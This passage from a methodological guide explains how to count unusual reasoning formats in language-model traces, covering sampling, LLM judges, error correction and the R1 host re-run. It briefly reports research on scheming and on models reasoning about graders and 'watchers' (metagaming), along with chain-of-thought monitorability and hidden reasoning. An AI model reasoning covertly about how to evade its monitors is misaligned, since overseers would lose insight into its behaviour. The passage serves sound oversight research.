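In a hypothetical test, shorthand appears in 40% of responses to the control, 37% to 43% for the various paraphrases, 70% for the longer problems, 39% for the pharmacy problems and 3% when the instruction about the box is removed. The paraphrases show that wording alone moves the rate by a few points, so the pharmacy result is not meaningfully different from the control. The rise on longer problems may come from longer responses, which the researcher can check by counting abbreviations per 100 words. The fall to 3% suggests that the shorthand depends on the instruction, which the pharmacy prompts still contained, so the researcher should run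 those problems again without it. If the rate also falls to about 3%, the shorthand carries over to a new subject, but only for users who ask for their answer in a box.

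## Recognising and counting unusual reasoning formats

A researcher who reports that a model used shorthand in 40% of its responses needs a definition of shorthand and a way to detect it. Most of what the public knows about strange reasoning comes from excerpts picked for being strange. The few published rates depend heavily on how the researchers ran the model and on who or what labelled the responses.

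### What the traces contain

Some traces contain fragments with no recoverable meaning. Jose (2025) studied 14 models in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* and reports that R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often lapsed into nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters, but their final responses were perfectly coherent. One R1 trace on a chemistry question includes the words "Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern". The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist, who quotes this passage in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, calls such text "token soup" and suspects that it comes from badly configured servers rather than the model's training.

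Reasoning that mixes languages is usually easier to follow, because the foreign words often fit the sentence. Mixing also occurs in models whose reasoning traces the public can't see. OpenAI reports in the system card for its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex that 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens are in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5.

OpenAI's models also have their own odd vocabulary. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a joint project with OpenAI on models that covertly pursue their own goals, Apollo Research warns that "non-standard terminology" makes some traces hard to interpret. Apollo calls it a "dialect" and provides a collection of snippets. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya on OpenAI's alignment blog, gives more examples. They use "metagaming"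 to mean reasoning about how a task is graded or monitored, outside the scenario in the prompt. In one trace, the model writes that "they can inspect vantage of conversation", and in another that the final reward "(makes illusions) may test" something. The post also lists "disclaim", "illusions" and "overshadows" as words that sometimes appear in degenerate reasoning.

These snippets are short excerpts chosen to illustrate a point. They show that the words occur, but we can't work out a rate from them. The same post counts some other terms. The model used "Redwood", apparently a reference to the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, more often than "OpenAI" across five alignment tests. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also tracked "reward", "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" through part of o3's reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The four words were rare early on but became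 more frequent, and they referred more often to something outside the story, such as a grader. We can learn little from these counts about how the model writes when it solves an equation, because all five tests put it in situations where it might well think about oversight.

Researchers who report a count also have to say which checkpoint it came from. According to *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems*, Schoen, who works at Apollo and has seen o3's traces from several stages of training, thinks the later fine-tuning on safety reasoning is the most likely reason why the traces are hard to read. If so, the strangest o3 excerpts are weak evidence about reinforcement learning on answers. The section "Finding out whether reinforcement learning caused the behaviour" covers this question.

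Outside evaluators sometimes see more than the public does, but with restrictions on what they can publish. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. Any trace quoted in such an account has therefore been selected by the evaluator and approved by the developer.

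### Reading a random sample first

Searching for well-known examples such as "disclaim" finds only what somebody has already noticed. Schoen and Nitishinskaya needed extensive manual review to spot that "watchers" and "scoreboard" had taken on new meanings, since both are ordinary English words and neither looks out of place in a sentence.

It is better to start by reading a random sample of complete traces before fixing any categories. A sample of fifty has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of including a format that occurs in 5% of traces. For a format that occurs in 1%, the chance is only about 40%, so finding rare formats requires a larger sample or an automatic filter to pick out candidates. The sample should include traces from the base model, with the labels removed, because readers who know which model has had reinforcement learning will tend to find strangeness in its traces. They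 should also read each trace to the end, since it may begin in tidy sentences and deteriorate after several thousand tokens.

The next step is to write definitions that a second person could apply. For the arrows and abbreviations of the word-problem model in the previous section, the definition might be "at least three consecutive steps without a verb, not counting equations". Language switches, undefined abbreviations, familiar words in unfamiliar senses, verbatim loops and plain nonsense are best counted separately, because they may have different causes and a single "weirdness" score would mix them up. Internal dialogue, where the trace reads like a conversation, also needs its own definition and is covered in "Testing whether the unusual reasoning helps produce the answer". Two people then label the same traces independently, and where they disagree, the definition usually needs revising.

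The count should use fresh prompts. A definition written around 50 traces will fit their quirks, and a researcher who chose a category because it was striking in that sample will probably overestimate how common it is. For the same reason, anyone who revises a definition after seeing the final counts should then collect a new set of responses.

### Counting words and languages

Word frequencies are the cheapest measure. For each word, the researcher divides its rate in the traces by its rate in a reference text:

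ratio = (occurrences in traces / words in traces) / (occurrences in reference / words in reference)

Suppose "overshadow" occurs 120 times in 2 million words of reasoning and twice in 10 million words of web text. Its rates are 60 and 0.2 per million words, so the ratio is 300. Schoen and Nitishinskaya used this kind of comparison with general web text to find extreme outliers.

The base model's traces on the same prompts are a much better reference than web text, because the subject is the same and only the training differs. Compared with web text, any set of maths traces will seem to use "coefficient" unusually often. Researchers usually add a small constant to every count, because a word absent from the reference would otherwise give an infinite ratio. They should also report the share of traces that contain the word alongside the ratio, since all 120 uses of "overshadow" could come from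 one trace stuck in a loop.

Word frequencies can miss a change in meaning, because a word can start to refer to something else while appearing just as often, as "aggregator" partly did in OpenAI's training run. Detecting this requires reading the word in context. Schoen and Nitishinskaya did this by sorting uses of each term by whether it referred to something inside or outside the story. Frequencies are also nearly useless for detecting compressed reasoning, which leaves words out rather than adding strange ones.

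A program can count Chinese characters in an English trace almost without error, but it needs a statistical classifier to tell English from French, and such classifiers are unreliable on a single word. Formulas, variable names and quotations from the question also produce false switches. As R1's responses to Chinese prompts showed, a model can switch language in many responses while very few of its tokens are in the other language, so researchers should report both the share of responses that switch and the share of tokens in the other language. Neither share distinguishes a well-chosen Chinese term from the random foreign syllables of token soup, because a language detector doesn't check whether the sentence makes sense.

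### Scoring legibility with a language model

Most researchers do this with an LLM judge, a language model that reads the trace and scores it on a written scale. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) provides a judge prompt that scores legibility and coverage. Legibility is whether a human can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the trace contains all the reasoning a human would need to produce the same final output. Separate scores are useful for shorthand, which can be readable but leave out the decisive step.

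A reasoning trace can have either property without reading like ordinary prose. *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems* cites a comparison in which o3 was more monitorable than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model known for its clean, readable traces. At least on those tests, a monitor can apparently extract what it needs from o3's odd wording.

A legibility scale has to specify the intended reader. An English-speaking chemist can read a string of chemical notation but not a paragraph in Chinese, while the reverse is true of a Chinese-speaking lawyer. If judges are asked only whether the text is "legible", each will make its own assumption about the reader. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* (2026) reports that illegibility scores were not very consistent from one LLM judge to another, and that they might partly have reflected Chinese tokens that made sense in context.

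In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues had thirteen models grade answers from nine others. Only the best and largest judges agreed reasonably well with people, and even their scores differed from human scores by up to 5 points. Because the study covered only answers, a researcher who wants to score reasoning traces has to validate the judge on traces.

Simple agreement is a poor test when the behaviour is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 traces are truly illegible, and a judge catches 90% of these and correctly passes 90% of the others. It will flag 45 illegible traces and 95 legible ones, so the measured rate is 14% instead of 5%, and two thirds of the flags are wrong. The judge agrees with the human labels 90% of the time. A judge that never flagged anything would agree 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, gives a more sensible comparison:

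κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if the two sets of labels were unrelated. The first judge has a kappa of 0.43 and the idle one has a kappa of 0. Reporting the judge's two error rates separately is even more useful, because they can be used to correct the measured rate, as "How many prompts, samples and training runs are needed" explains.

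Emmons and colleagues also tested their judge on traces they had deliberately degraded, which shows whether the score responds to damage. For unusual formats, it is just as important to test whether the score stays about the same after a change that should not matter to the named reader. For a bilingual reader, one could accurately translate a few sentences of a clear trace into Chinese. If the illegibility score rises sharply, it partly reflects the language used rather than how hard the trace is to read.

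Question difficulty is harder to account for. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024) found that language models have more trouble judging solutions to difficult maths problems. If a judge also has more trouble following correct reasoning about these problems, it may call the text illegible when only the subject is difficult. This could explain why Jose reports that illegibility increases with question difficulty. To check, one could have experts label easy and hard traces and compare the judge's error rates on the two.

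### Giving the trace to a weaker model

Instead of asking for an opinion about the trace, a researcher can test whether another model is able to use it. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Reasoning Trace Legibility*, did this on a large scale with a framework they call Legi-Val. The March 2026 version covers 99,528 traces from 12 open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions (the GPQA benchmark) and word puzzles from the *New York Times*. The procedure is as follows:

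1. Take a trace that led its author, the "teacher" model, to a correct answer, and split it into sentences.
2. Show a weaker "student" model the beginning of the trace, and let it continue for up to 1,024 tokens.
3. If no answer emerges, prompt the student for a final answer.
4. Repeat with longer and longer portions of the trace.

The students were Phi-3.5-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, neither of which had special training in reasoning. If f(k) is the student's accuracy after k of the m portions, the main score is the average accuracy over all of them:

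FOTU = (1/m) × Σ f(k)

FOTU stands for first-order transfer utility. If a student scores 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% after successive quarters of the trace, the FOTU is 50%. If it scores 10% after each of the first three quarters and 90% after the last, because the teacher's trace skips the essential steps and just gives the result, the FOTU is 30%. A second-order score (SOTU) measures how evenly the student's first successes are spread along the trace. The framework also records length, repetition and backtracking.

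GPT-OSS-120B had the highest accuracy of the 12 models, 82%, but ranked eleventh on FOTU. The least accurate model, a small Nemotron with 49%, ranked first. Roytburg and colleagues conclude that the best-performing models have some of the least legible traces. R1 is a large exception, ranking second on accuracy and third on FOTU. In a revised version, which replaces the word puzzles with law school admission questions, the correlation between accuracy and FOTU is −0.39.

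A high FOTU does not necessarily mean that the student followed the reasoning. Many reasoning models reach an answer early and spend the rest of the trace checking it, so a student that sees the answer a third of the way through can copy it from then on. The rankings are consistent with this explanation. The two models with the highest FOTU have the lowest SOTU, and the two rankings correlate at −0.68 over all 12 models. Longer traces also tend to score higher on FOTU, with a correlation of +0.68 in the revised version.

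That version also tests the score against a more practical task, in which a weak monitor judges whether a trace is correct. The monitor's precision is the share of flagged traces that are actually wrong. On mathematics traces with planted errors, the teacher's FOTU correlated with one monitor's precision at 0.90, and at 0.84 after adjusting for trace length. On GPQA, the same adjustment reduced the correlation from 0.77 to −0.09. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that small models lack the facts needed to check graduate-level science. These correlations are rough because they come from only about a dozen teachers, but transfer looks like a better guide to legibility in mathematics than in chemistry.

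The restriction to correct answers is a more serious problem for someone studying strange formats. If nonsense tends to occur in failed attempts, the filter removes the traces they want to study. The student may also understand traces that a human can't. For example, a multilingual model may easily follow a trace that switches between English and Chinese, while its human supervisor may not. A useful variation would be to compare the student's accuracy when given the original trace with its accuracy when given a plain English rewrite that adds no steps.

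### Jose's R1 result and the re-run

Jose's legibility study found frequent nonsense in the reasoning of R1, R1-Zero and QwQ. It also reported that Claude models wrote more legibly and that larger models of the same type tended to write less legibly. Jose then cut the reasoning off at a legibility threshold and made the model answer from what remained, and accuracy fell by 53%. Jose took this as a sign that the illegible portions contribute to performance. That inference is examined in "Testing whether the unusual reasoning helps produce the answer".

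For R1, the experiment used the first 100 questions of GPQA Diamond, a difficult subset of GPQA, with the multiple-choice options removed. The model answered each question three times, and GPT-4o scored every trace for legibility, with higher scores meaning less legible. Jose reached R1 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to various hosting companies, and according to the saved logs, all the requests went to Targon.

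In nostalgebraist's experience, R1's traces were long but fluent, even on hard questions. He ran Jose's code again with the same settings, but through another host, Novita. These are the results, along with his recalculation from Jose's saved data:

| | Jose's paper | Jose's saved data (Targon) | Re-run (Novita) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean illegibility | 4.30 | 4.305 | 2.280 |
| Standard deviation | 2.13 | 2.135 | 0.755 |
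| Score of 3 or more | 70% | 79.3% | 33% |
| Score of 5 or more | 45% | 34.9% | 0.5% |
| Score of 7 or more | 29.4% | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | not given | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct | not given | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | not given | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The summary of the re-run rounds the new mean to 2.30. No trace scored above 5. The percentages in the paper don't match the saved data, for reasons nostalgebraist could not find, but the gap between the two hosts is far larger than this discrepancy. The gap is also too large to be due to chance, since the difference in means is about nine standard errors even if we treat the three responses to each question as one.

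Three of the Novita traces scored exactly 5. The faults listed in GPT-4o's comments were chemical notation that might confuse an unfamiliar reader, a convoluted naming process and repetitive explanations, none of which is gibberish. A score of 5 can evidently mean "technical and long-winded", so the paper's figure of 45% at 5 or above would be hard to interpret even without the problem of the host.

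Novita's R1 gave fewer wrong answers than Targon's over all 100 questions, which is evidence against the idea that Novita was the faulty host and had flattened R1's natural style. The difference was greatest on the questions where Targon's traces had been least legible (an average score of at least 7). On those, 78% of Targon's answers were wrong, against 48% of Novita's. This gap is probably exaggerated, because the questions were selected using Targon's three attempts, which went badly partly by chance, while Novita's attempts played no part in the selection. The comparison over all 100 questions doesn't have this flaw.

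Jose found the re-run "pretty convincing" and accepted that some of the paper's claims lack good evidence. According to Jose, the judge had also inflated some scores for reasoning that was legible but hard to follow, though this seemed a smaller problem. Jose added that comparing the hosts on capability tests would have been better than trusting OpenRouter's labels. Jose still thinks some of the other results are interesting and that the Qwen results may depend less on the host, but is not confident of this.

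Jose still maintained that illegible reasoning could be worse than the legible reasoning a model might have produced and yet better than no reasoning at all. nostalgebraist agreed, and said he had meant only the comparison with legible reasoning. In a separate experiment with 100 responses to each of 100 questions, Jose had found very little overall correlation between legibility and correctness, although on many individual questions legible traces did clearly better or worse.

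The re-run therefore undermines the claim that R1 often writes nonsense on GPQA questions when served properly. It did not test R1-Zero or QwQ. It also doesn't show what was wrong at Targon, because changing hosts can change several settings at once.

### Settings to check before counting

The dispute over R1 suggests a list of things to record and vary before attributing a strange format to training:

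| Setting | How it can change the count | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting provider | A faulty installation can produce nonsense | Compare hosts on a benchmark, or run the weights on one's own hardware |
| Quantisation | Storing the weights with fewer bits introduces small errors | Run a subset of prompts at full precision |
| Sampling temperature | A higher temperature makes improbable tokens more frequent | Repeat the count at a lower temperature and at the developer's recommended one |
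| Chat template | Wrong or missing markers put the model in an unfamiliar situation | Compare the exact input text with the developer's template |
| Token limit | The model runs out of room before it answers | Count empty and cut-off answers separately |
| Judge | Different judges apply different standards | Score the same saved traces with a second judge and with people |

A host's labels can't replace these checks. Jose had recalled that the hosts with legible traces were the ones marked as serving a quantised model, which made it seem that quantisation had damaged the legible traces. As far as nostalgebraist could tell, Targon and Novita both used the same 8-bit format, so quantisation alone does not explain the difference between them. Jose also noticed that a low temperature reduced illegible reasoning. This is a reason to report the temperature, but not to choose the one that gives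 the most legible traces, since users may run the model at a different temperature.

The token limit nearly caused a second problem. In nostalgebraist's first attempt, OpenRouter sent some requests to Novita and some to Microsoft's Azure, and many of the Azure responses had no final answer, apparently because the model was still reasoning when it reached the limit. He dropped Azure and started again. Dropping a host after seeing its output is generally risky, but he did it because answers were missing, not because of the legibility scores. A token limit can distort a comparison of training stages more subtly. If reinforcement learning has made the traces longer, the same limit will cut off more of the trained model's responses than the base model's.

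Researchers should store each response with the name of the host that produced it. nostalgebraist needed such a log to establish that Jose's requests all went to Targon, although the configuration also listed a second company. When researchers compare a model before and after training, they should run both versions with the same software and settings. Otherwise a difference between two servers will look like an effect of reinforcement learning.

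### When the company hides the reasoning

Outsiders cannot count anything in the raw traces of many commercial models. *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026) explains that the reasoning ChatGPT displays is only a summary. The APIs for Claude and OpenAI's models return the real reasoning to the developer's application, but it is encrypted and placed in hidden fields.

Summaries are a poor place to look for unusual formats because summarisers tend to turn shorthand into sentences, translate foreign words and leave out nonsense. A clean summary therefore reveals almost nothing about the wording of the original. Roytburg and colleagues excluded GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash because a comparison with the open models would have measured the summarising as well as the reasoning. To estimate the loss roughly, a researcher can have a language model summarise open-model traces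 with known oddities and count how many oddities survive, though the company's own summariser may behave differently.

Summaries of a model's reasoning are better evidence of its content than of its format. If a summary mentions a grader that the prompt did not, the model may well have been thinking about one, but a summary that doesn't mention a grader is only weak evidence that the model wasn't.

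Researchers can still run every test in the previous section on the final answers, checking whether they switch language, lapse into abbreviations or lose accuracy when the prompt changes. The interfaces also report how many tokens a request used. If the model starts to use far fewer tokens on the same problems with no loss of accuracy, its hidden reasoning may have become more compressed, or it may equally have stopped re-checking its answers. When asked to write out its reasoning in the visible reply, the model writes for readers, and the style may differ greatly from that of the hidden trace.

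Outsiders can read the traces of an open model from the same company, such as GPT-OSS-120B, but they can't check how its training may differ from that of the commercial models. The most direct solution is for the developer to do the counting. An outside group could supply the prompts, the definitions and a validated judge, and the company could run them on the raw traces and publish the rates with a random sample of excerpts. OpenAI's counts of "Redwood" and "watchers" show that a company can release such figures without releasing the traces.

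## How many prompts, samples and training runs are needed

In an invented example, a model picked up a shorthand during RLVR on maths problems, and a researcher wants to know how often it appears on legal questions. The researcher writes 400 held-out prompts and samples five responses to each, 2,000 in all. Whether that is enough depends on how rare the shorthand is, and on whether the researcher wants to describe this one model, compare it with its base model or draw a conclusion about the training method.

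### What zero occurrences can rule out

Suppose the researcher starts with one response to each prompt, reads all 400 and finds no shorthand. If the true rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^400. By convention, the highest rate still compatible with the result is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^400 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/400) ≈ 0.75%

If a behaviour never appears in n trials and n is large, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 400 prompts the limit is 0.75%, and a rate that high would still produce 7,500 shorthand traces in a million legal questions. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 prompts with no occurrences.

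The rule assumes that the prompts are independent draws from the requests the researcher wants to describe, so 400 questions on contract law put no limit on the rate for criminal law. It also assumes that the reader catches every instance. If the reader misses one in ten, the limit rises to about 0.83%.

### Repeated samples from the same prompt

If none of the 2,000 responses contained shorthand, the upper limit of 0.15% given by the rule of three would be too low, because responses to the same prompt are not independent. If something in a prompt sets off the shorthand, several of its five responses will probably contain it.

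The within-prompt correlation ρ measures this similarity. It is 0 if the choice of prompt makes no difference and 1 if all responses to a prompt always agree. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, uses a formula from survey research, Leslie Kish's design effect, to show what the correlation costs:

DEFF = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

Here n is the number of samples per prompt. With a correlation of 0.5 and five samples, the design effect is 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, so 2,000 responses give about as much information as 667 independent ones. If none of them contains shorthand, the upper limit on its rate is roughly 0.45%. But a researcher who has seen no shorthand can't estimate the correlation, so it is safer to report 0.75%, which holds even if all five responses to a prompt always agree.

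At the same correlation, other ways of spending the effort give very different results:

| Prompts × samples | Responses | Design effect | Worth in independent responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 × 1 | 400 | 1 | 400 |
| 400 × 5 | 2,000 | 3 | 667 |
| 400 × 50 | 20,000 | 25.5 | 784 |
| 1,000 × 2 | 2,000 | 1.5 | 1,333 |
| 2,000 × 1 | 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 |

However many samples are drawn from the 400 prompts, they can't estimate a single rate more precisely than 800 independent responses would. New prompts are therefore much more useful than new samples for this purpose, although writing prompts takes longer than drawing samples.

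Suppose that 40 of the 2,000 responses contain shorthand, a rate of 2%. Treating all the responses as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1.4% to 2.6%. With a design effect of 3, the standard error grows by a factor of √3 and the interval widens to about 0.9% to 3.1%.

The researcher can calculate the interval without knowing the correlation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends averaging the scores for each question and calculating the standard error from those 400 averages. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluations, uses a bootstrap instead. It repeatedly draws prompts at random with replacement, keeps all the responses to each prompt together, and recalculates the rate to measure how much it varies. Either method can give too narrow an interval if there are few prompts (*GYROval* cites a minimum of about 50 clusters) or if all 40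 instances came from a handful of prompts.

Prompts can also be related to each other. The design in "Choosing prompts that lie outside the training distribution" produces several versions of each seed problem, and these belong in one cluster. Miller measured the effect of clustering on MGSM, which contains 250 maths problems, each in ten languages. The standard error was 0.86 points when every question was treated as independent and 1.62 points when translations of the same problem were grouped. On DROP, where many questions share a passage of text, grouping tripled the standard error. Such mistakes appear to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Solomon Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

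Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature to reduce noise, unless the researcher wants to study the model at that lower temperature. A prompt that produces shorthand in one response out of five at the normal temperature might never produce it at temperature zero, so the more stable count would not show how often the model uses shorthand at the normal temperature.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

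Reading 2,000 traces takes a long time, so the researcher may give the job to an LLM judge (the previous section covers how to choose and validate one). Two numbers describe its errors. Sensitivity, q₁, is the share of real instances that it flags, and specificity, q₀, is the share of other responses that it correctly passes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the rate p that such a judge will report when the true rate is θ:

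p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

Suppose the true rate is 1% and the judge has 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity. The judge then flags 0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 2.88% of responses. Among the 2,000 responses, it correctly flags 18 of the 20 real instances and wrongly flags about 40 of the other 1,980, so about two thirds of the flagged responses are false positives.

Solving the equation for θ gives the true rate:

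θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

In the example, the corrected rate is (0.0288 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.98 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.0088 / 0.88 = 1%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language models. An uncorrected judge overestimates how often rare behaviours occur and underestimates common ones, and with these error rates the switch happens at a true rate of 16.7%.

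For a rare behaviour, the corrected rate depends heavily on the exact specificity. If the specificity were 98.5% instead of 98%, the same 2.88% would correspond to a true rate of 1.6%. At 97.5%, the true rate would be 0.4%, and below about 97.1% the formula gives a negative rate.

The confidence interval that Lee and colleagues propose therefore includes the uncertainty from using human labels to estimate the two error rates. If people label 500 responses without shorthand to estimate the specificity, the uncertainty in that estimate alone gives a margin of about ±1.4 points around the 1% under their formula, however many responses the judge labels. Reducing the margin to ±0.5 points would take about 3,800 such human labels, nearly twice the number of responses in the experiment.

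Having people read the 58 or so responses that the judge flagged takes much less work. They remove the false alarms, which leaves 18 real instances, and dividing 18 by the judge's sensitivity of 90% gives 20. The researcher still needs to estimate the sensitivity, but an error in it matters less. If the sensitivity were really 80%, the rate would be 1.1% instead of 1%.

The judge may also make more mistakes on one model's traces than on another's. Suppose the true rate is 1% before and after training, but the judge's specificity is 98% on the base model's short traces and 96% on the trained model's long ones. The measured rate will rise from 2.9% to 4.9% even though the true rate is the same. The labelled sample should therefore include traces from both models and from every set of prompts.

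### Comparing the same prompts before and after training

The best way to measure a change is to give both versions of the model the same prompts and compare their responses prompt by prompt. *Aligning Thoughts with Answers* (Sun, Kao and colleagues, 2026) did this with a model that looks at a photograph, reads a request such as "I need to sit down" and draws a box around a suitable object. Reinforcement learning rewarded the position of the box and the output format, but not whether the reasoning was about the right object. The team counted a response as "thinking drift" if the box was correct but the answer named the wrong category of object.

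The base model was a 3-billion-parameter model after SFT on reasoning traces. Sun, Kao and colleagues tested it before and after 500 steps of reinforcement learning on the same 10,000 samples, and drift rose from 4.01% to 4.98%. Their figures imply this breakdown:

| | No drift after training | Drift after training |
|---|---|---|
| **No drift before training** | 9,370 | 229 |
| **Drift before training** | 132 | 269 |

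McNemar's test uses only the 361 samples on which the two versions differ. If training had no effect on drift, each would be equally likely to drift only before training or only after it. The exact p-value is twice the probability of at least 229 heads in 361 tosses of a fair coin, or 3.7 × 10⁻⁷. An unpaired comparison of 4.01% with 4.98% gives a p-value of about 0.001 and would need about 2.4 times as many samples to match the precision of the paired test.

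The rise is therefore very unlikely to be due to the choice of test samples. It is less certain that the rise reflects a change in the reasoning, because Sun, Kao and colleagues judged drift by the object's label in the final answer and did not examine the thinking text. Of the boxes that became correct during training, 15.8% had a wrong label, 2.4 times the rate among boxes that were correct before training. This difference is weaker evidence than it looks, because the base model had got those samples wrong, and it may well mislabel more objects on hard samples. A fairer comparison would be with the 402 boxes that were correct only before training.

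In the shorthand example, with one response per prompt, McNemar's test can't reach the usual 5% threshold unless at least six prompts change in the same direction (2 × 0.5⁶ ≈ 0.03). Six of 400 prompts is a rise of 1.5 percentage points, so the test can't detect an increase from 0% to 1%. With five responses per prompt, the researcher can instead calculate the difference in rates for each prompt, average these differences, and base the standard error on how much they vary across prompts.

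Repeated samples help more in a paired comparison, where two models answer the same prompts, than in estimating a single rate. Some prompts produce more shorthand than others in both models, and this shared variation cancels out when the researcher subtracts one rate from the other. Much of the remaining noise comes from sampling, and extra samples reduce it. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. With one answer per problem and no pairing, the smallest detectable difference between two typical models is about 11 points. Pairing and averaging over repeated answers lowers it to 2 to 4 points. These figures are for correct answers, and those for a rare format may differ.

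*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* adds the useful check of running the whole comparison on two batches of responses from the same model. If much more than 5% of such comparisons are significant, there is a fault in the sampling, the judge or the statistics.

### Several training runs

A small p-value in a before-and-after test is evidence about only one trained model, but the claim that RLVR on maths problems produces shorthand on legal questions is about a training method. The method's results vary by chance, because the training seed usually determines the order of the prompts and which rollouts the model samples. A rare format that happens to appear in a few correct rollouts may become common in one run and stay rare in another with the same settings but a different seed.

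Suppose five training runs that differ only in their seed produce shorthand on 0.2%, 0.4%, 0.9%, 1.0% and 2.5% of legal questions. The mean is 1.0%, and a 95% confidence interval based on the variation between runs is zero to about 2.1%. A researcher with only the fifth model could test it on 20,000 new prompts and report 2.5% ± 0.2 points. That would be an excellent estimate for that model, but the interval excludes the rates of the other four runs, so it would be a poor estimate for the training method.

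Ordinary error bars miss the variation between training seeds because a seed affects the answers to all questions at once. Wang compared pairs of models that differed only in their seed. On the nq benchmark, more pairs differed significantly than chance would produce, and on HellaSwag, fewer did. So even if seeds hardly affect accuracy on one benchmark, they may still matter for shorthand.

The number of runs needed depends on the claim. If the shorthand appears in five runs out of five, the reasoning behind the rule of three shows that it might appear in only 55% of all such runs (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). To compare runs with and without some feature of the training, three of each are too few for a permutation test, which calculates how often a random regrouping of the runs would separate them at least as clearly. Even if all three runs with the feature have higher rates than all three without it,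 the two-sided p-value is 2/20 = 0.10. With four of each, it is 2/70 ≈ 0.03.

Checkpoints saved during one run do not count as separate runs, because each develops from the one before. For a released model such as DeepSeek-R1, there is only one final model to test, so the conclusion should be about that model.

### Confirming a discovery on new prompts

Researchers often find strange behaviour by running a model on many prompts and looking for the worst cases. Suppose each of the 400 legal prompts has a 1% chance of producing shorthand in any response. With five samples per prompt, about 20 prompts will show it at least once, and each of those will appear to have a rate of at least 20%. If the researcher samples those 20 prompts another five times each, about one of the 100 new responses will contain shorthand.

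The new samples test whether these particular prompts really provoke the behaviour, but not any explanation of what the prompts have in common. If the researcher notices that several of the prompts concern tenancy law, the next step is to write new tenancy questions, keep the definition, judge and settings fixed, and count how often the behaviour occurs.

Searching through subgroups causes the same problem. If the researcher divides the prompts into 20 areas of law and runs an independent test on each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false discovery is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. *evalci* can apply Holm's correction to every comparison, including any the researcher might prefer not to report. The smallest of 20 p-values must then be below 0.05/20 = 0.0025, the next below 0.05/19, and so on until one fails. But no formula can correct for the patterns a researcher considered and rejected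 while reading traces, because nobody counted them. Testing on new prompts avoids this problem if the researcher chooses the hypothesis before seeing any responses to them.

### Average success and consistency

An average rate does not show how successes or failures are spread over the prompts. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters for correct answers. They tested 18 models on a benchmark of 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four closely related variants.

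*Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the best five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They also succeeded at least once in four tries for every question family (a version of pass@k, covered in the next section). But when a model had to be right on repeated tries and on all four variants, their scores averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. The confidence intervals treat each family as one unit.

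These figures do not represent everyday reliability. Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it at least once in four tries, so models are more likely to fail these questions than typical ones. The gap between average success and consistency is still informative, because both scores come from the same questions.

A model's consistency can't be calculated from its average accuracy alone. Suppose a model is right 97% of the time. If every attempt has an independent 3% chance of failing, the model will get all 16 attempts at a question right only 61% of the time. If it always fails on 3% of the questions and never on the rest, it will get all 16 attempts right on 97% of the questions.

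If a model answers 400 legal questions five times each and 20 of the 2,000 responses contain shorthand in their reasoning, the shorthand may come from four prompts that produce it every time or from 20 prompts that produce it once each. The behaviour rate is 1% either way, so the researcher should also report how many prompts produced shorthand at least once and how many did so in all five responses. A lawyer who needs a readable trace could usually get one by asking the same question again if the shorthand is spread over 20 prompts, but probably not if it is concentrated in four.

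## Checking whether the behaviour was already in the model before training

A researcher who finds shorthand in 1% of a trained model's responses to legal questions will want to know whether the base model wrote it too. If it did, training may have sharpened an existing behaviour, as it did with language mixing in the Qwen models. Most research on this question concerns correct answers rather than reasoning formats, and its standard measure is pass@k.

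### Pass@k for answers and for behaviours

To estimate pass@k, the chance that at least one of k responses to a problem is correct, a researcher could simply draw k responses, but the result would depend heavily on luck. The usual method is to draw a larger number n, count the c correct responses, and calculate how often a random selection of k of them would include at least one correct response:

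pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

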